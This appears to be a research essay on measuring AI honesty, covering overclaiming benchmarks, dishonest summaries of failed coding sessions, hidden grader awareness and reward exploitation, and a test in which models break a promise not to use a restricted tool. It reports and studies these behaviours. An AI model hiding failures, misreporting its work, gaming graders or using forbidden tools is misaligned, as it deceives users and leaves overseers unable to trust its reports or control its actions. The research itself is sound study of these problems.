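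A lack of checking doesn't fully explain the differences either. Opus 5 checked its own work an average of 23.9 times per run, compared with 0.58 for Gemma. It used a source-checking tool in 30 percent of its runs, close to Sol's 34 percent, but overclaimed about five times as often as Sol.

These comparisons depend on the judges, one of which was Sol itself. Sol scored its own runs 0.83 points higher than the other judges' scores would predict. But even if Sol never tagged its own runs, the other two judges tagged at most 9.6 percent of them on average, and even if Sol tagged every run by Gemini 3.6 Flash, the other two tagged at least 52 percent of those. So Sol's bias can't explain the gap between those two models. The figure for Opus 5 is less certain, because a single judge could have produced it by tagging nearly all of its runs, and Sol was unusually harsh on Opus 5 overall.

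No person scored any of the runs, and the three judges often disagreed. At least one tagged 54.4 percent of the runs for overclaiming, but all three tagged only 12.9 percent. Each model attempted each request only once.

K-Bench did not vary how easily someone could check the work. The closest comparison is between requests with and without attached files. The judges tagged 33.9 percent of assessments for overclaiming when requests had files and 25.4 percent when they did not. A reader has to open the files to confirm what a model says about them, so the difference could arise because those responses are harder to check. But models also did worse overall on requests with files, and they had more material to misdescribe.

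Every model scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, by 1.11 points on average. Training that rewards a good appearance would produce this gap, but the gap would also arise without it, because writing clearly about an analysis is easier than doing the analysis correctly.

### Claims that nobody can check

An audit of encyclopedia articles written by language models shows why honesty is hard to measure where evidence is scarce. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports verdicts on 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims the auditors could confirm fell from 94 to 56 percent. The share they found false stayed below 2 percent, and they could neither confirm nor refute the rest.

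*LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model made more unverifiable claims about obscure subjects, not more false ones. Over 96 percent of the claims that the auditors could settle were true, even for the most obscure subjects. But at least 42 percent of the claims about those subjects were unverifiable, and the audit doesn't establish that these were equally accurate. If a quarter of them were false, the true error rate would be above 10 percent, and the audit's results would be the same. An auditor who relies on published sources will miss much the same errors as a rater with a search engine, so the audit cannot show whether a model has learned to take advantage of what such raters miss.

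Developers can measure honesty more easily when they know what went wrong. Anthropic asks its models to summarize coding sessions in which tests have failed and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's summary of the company's published results, reports that 65.2 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8, 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 6.0 percent for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. It adds that Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a design decision than to report it. Calling a bug a design decision is harder to mark as false than leaving it out, so this kind of dishonesty may remain after training removes the obvious kind, though only 6 percent of Mythos 5's summaries were dishonest in any way.

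The improvement fits Greenblatt's forecast from April, two months before these figures appeared. He expected the forms of overselling that are easy to notice and measure to decline quickly, and he thought there was about a 70 percent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. He also thought similar behavior would very likely persist where experts disagree and checking a task takes nearly as much work as doing it. A habit that appeared in most summaries from one model had nearly disappeared in later ones, which gives some reason for optimism. But a coding session leaves a record of every failed test, so the result is weak evidence about work without such a record.

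Anthropic reported that its automated assessment found little misaligned behavior, including deception, in Mythos 5, about as much as in Opus 4.8. Two months earlier, Greenblatt had objected to such assessments in general. Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led him to expect well-behaved models, but he found that they behaved much worse. He attributed the difference partly to his unusual tasks and partly to developers improving the behaviors they measure.

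### Models that reason about their graders

Developers have reported more direct evidence of evaluator modeling, mostly from training and tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, has a section on the model's unstated awareness of graders during training. The report also describes cases where the model hid wrongdoing, such as having had access to the correct answer.

For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Digital Applied reports that in coding environments where a model could easily exploit the grader, about 24 percent of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and it describes 6 percent as actively exploitative. The models almost never wrote about this awareness, so Anthropic had to look for it in their internal activity. The awareness mostly affected presentation. The models hedged, repeated that they had done what the user asked, and pointed out their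 own transparency. It did not seem to change the code itself.

Anthropic then altered the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness and test whether it caused any of the habits. Some of the habits that graders seemed to reward became less frequent, and the model earned less reward for its behavior. This is better evidence than a correlation. But Anthropic also found that the awareness was less active in deployment. When Anthropic made the training environments look more like real use, some of the coding habits changed considerably, although the awareness decreased slightly at most. So some of the model's behavior seems to depend on how the task looks, whether or not the model represents a grader.

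OpenAI's models show a similar mixture. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, worked with OpenAI to compare two checkpoints of one model during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. In 2.0 percent of cases, the earlier checkpoint reasoned in writing about being evaluated, and the later one did so in 20.6 percent. In August 2026, METR found that agents in an OpenAI test seemed to be trying to learn how they were being scored. Writing about a grader doesn't prove that a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, so Højmark and colleagues changed those beliefs with synthetic documents.

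In one of the tests, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Some copies of the model had read documents in which the grader rewarded finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had read the reverse. A checkpoint from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time after reading the first set of documents and 9 percent after reading the second. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

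Here, the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about its evaluator, and this dependence grew with further training. That is hard to explain as a fixed habit, and it shows that a policy can learn to model its evaluator from ordinary capability training. But these checkpoints had no safety training, so released models may behave differently. The documents also stated the grader's preferences outright, as they did in the experiment by Marks and colleagues.

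### Harder work or learned avoidance

Work that is hard to check may also be harder to do, which would give a model more failures to hide. Suppose a model fails on 10 percent of checkable tasks and 40 percent of uncheckable ones, and hides half of its failures on both. It will overclaim on 5 percent of checkable tasks and 20 percent of uncheckable ones, although it is equally honest on both. K-Bench counts overclaiming across all of a model's runs, so it can't distinguish a model that fails often from one that often hides its failures. The test with coding sessions avoids this problem because every session contains failures.

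Hard tasks could help teach a model to hide failures during training, as well as give it more occasions to do so. In the bluffing experiments, false verdicts were advantageous when honest attempts rarely succeeded. Greenblatt notes that Mythos Preview cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. Honest attempts at those tasks never succeed, so a model gets no reward for honesty unless the grader rewards admitting failure.

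Models may also have had less training on work that is hard to check. Reinforcement learning is easiest to run on tasks that a program can score, so a model could report carefully on code because it has had more practice there. On a literature review, it may fall back on the confident tone of the finished human writing it learned from. Greenblatt suspects that models' lack of effort on conceptual writing has partly separate causes from their overselling, and this could be one of them. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run would help distinguish this explanation from learned avoidance. If a model hides more failures on uncheckable work before reinforcement learning begins, and the gap doesn't grow, its reward did not create the difference. If the gap opens during reinforcement learning on tasks that the grader can't check, learned avoidance is the better explanation.

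The most informative observation would come from giving a model the same task while varying what it is told about checking. Researchers could ask it to analyze several data files, one of them unreadable, and say in half of the prompts that a program will verify every file's results and in the other half that someone will read the summary. The task is equally hard and familiar in both versions, so under the rival explanations the model should hide the unreadable file equally often. If learned avoidance is the cause, it should hide the file more often when no program will check.

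Another version could separate cues from evaluator modeling by letting the model read a verification program that skips the unreadable file. A policy that responds to the mention of a check would still report the problem, while one that predicts what the check will catch would hide it. Both versions would also need prompts in which every file is readable, to count how often the model reports problems that don't exist. No published study of a deployed model seems to have made this comparison.
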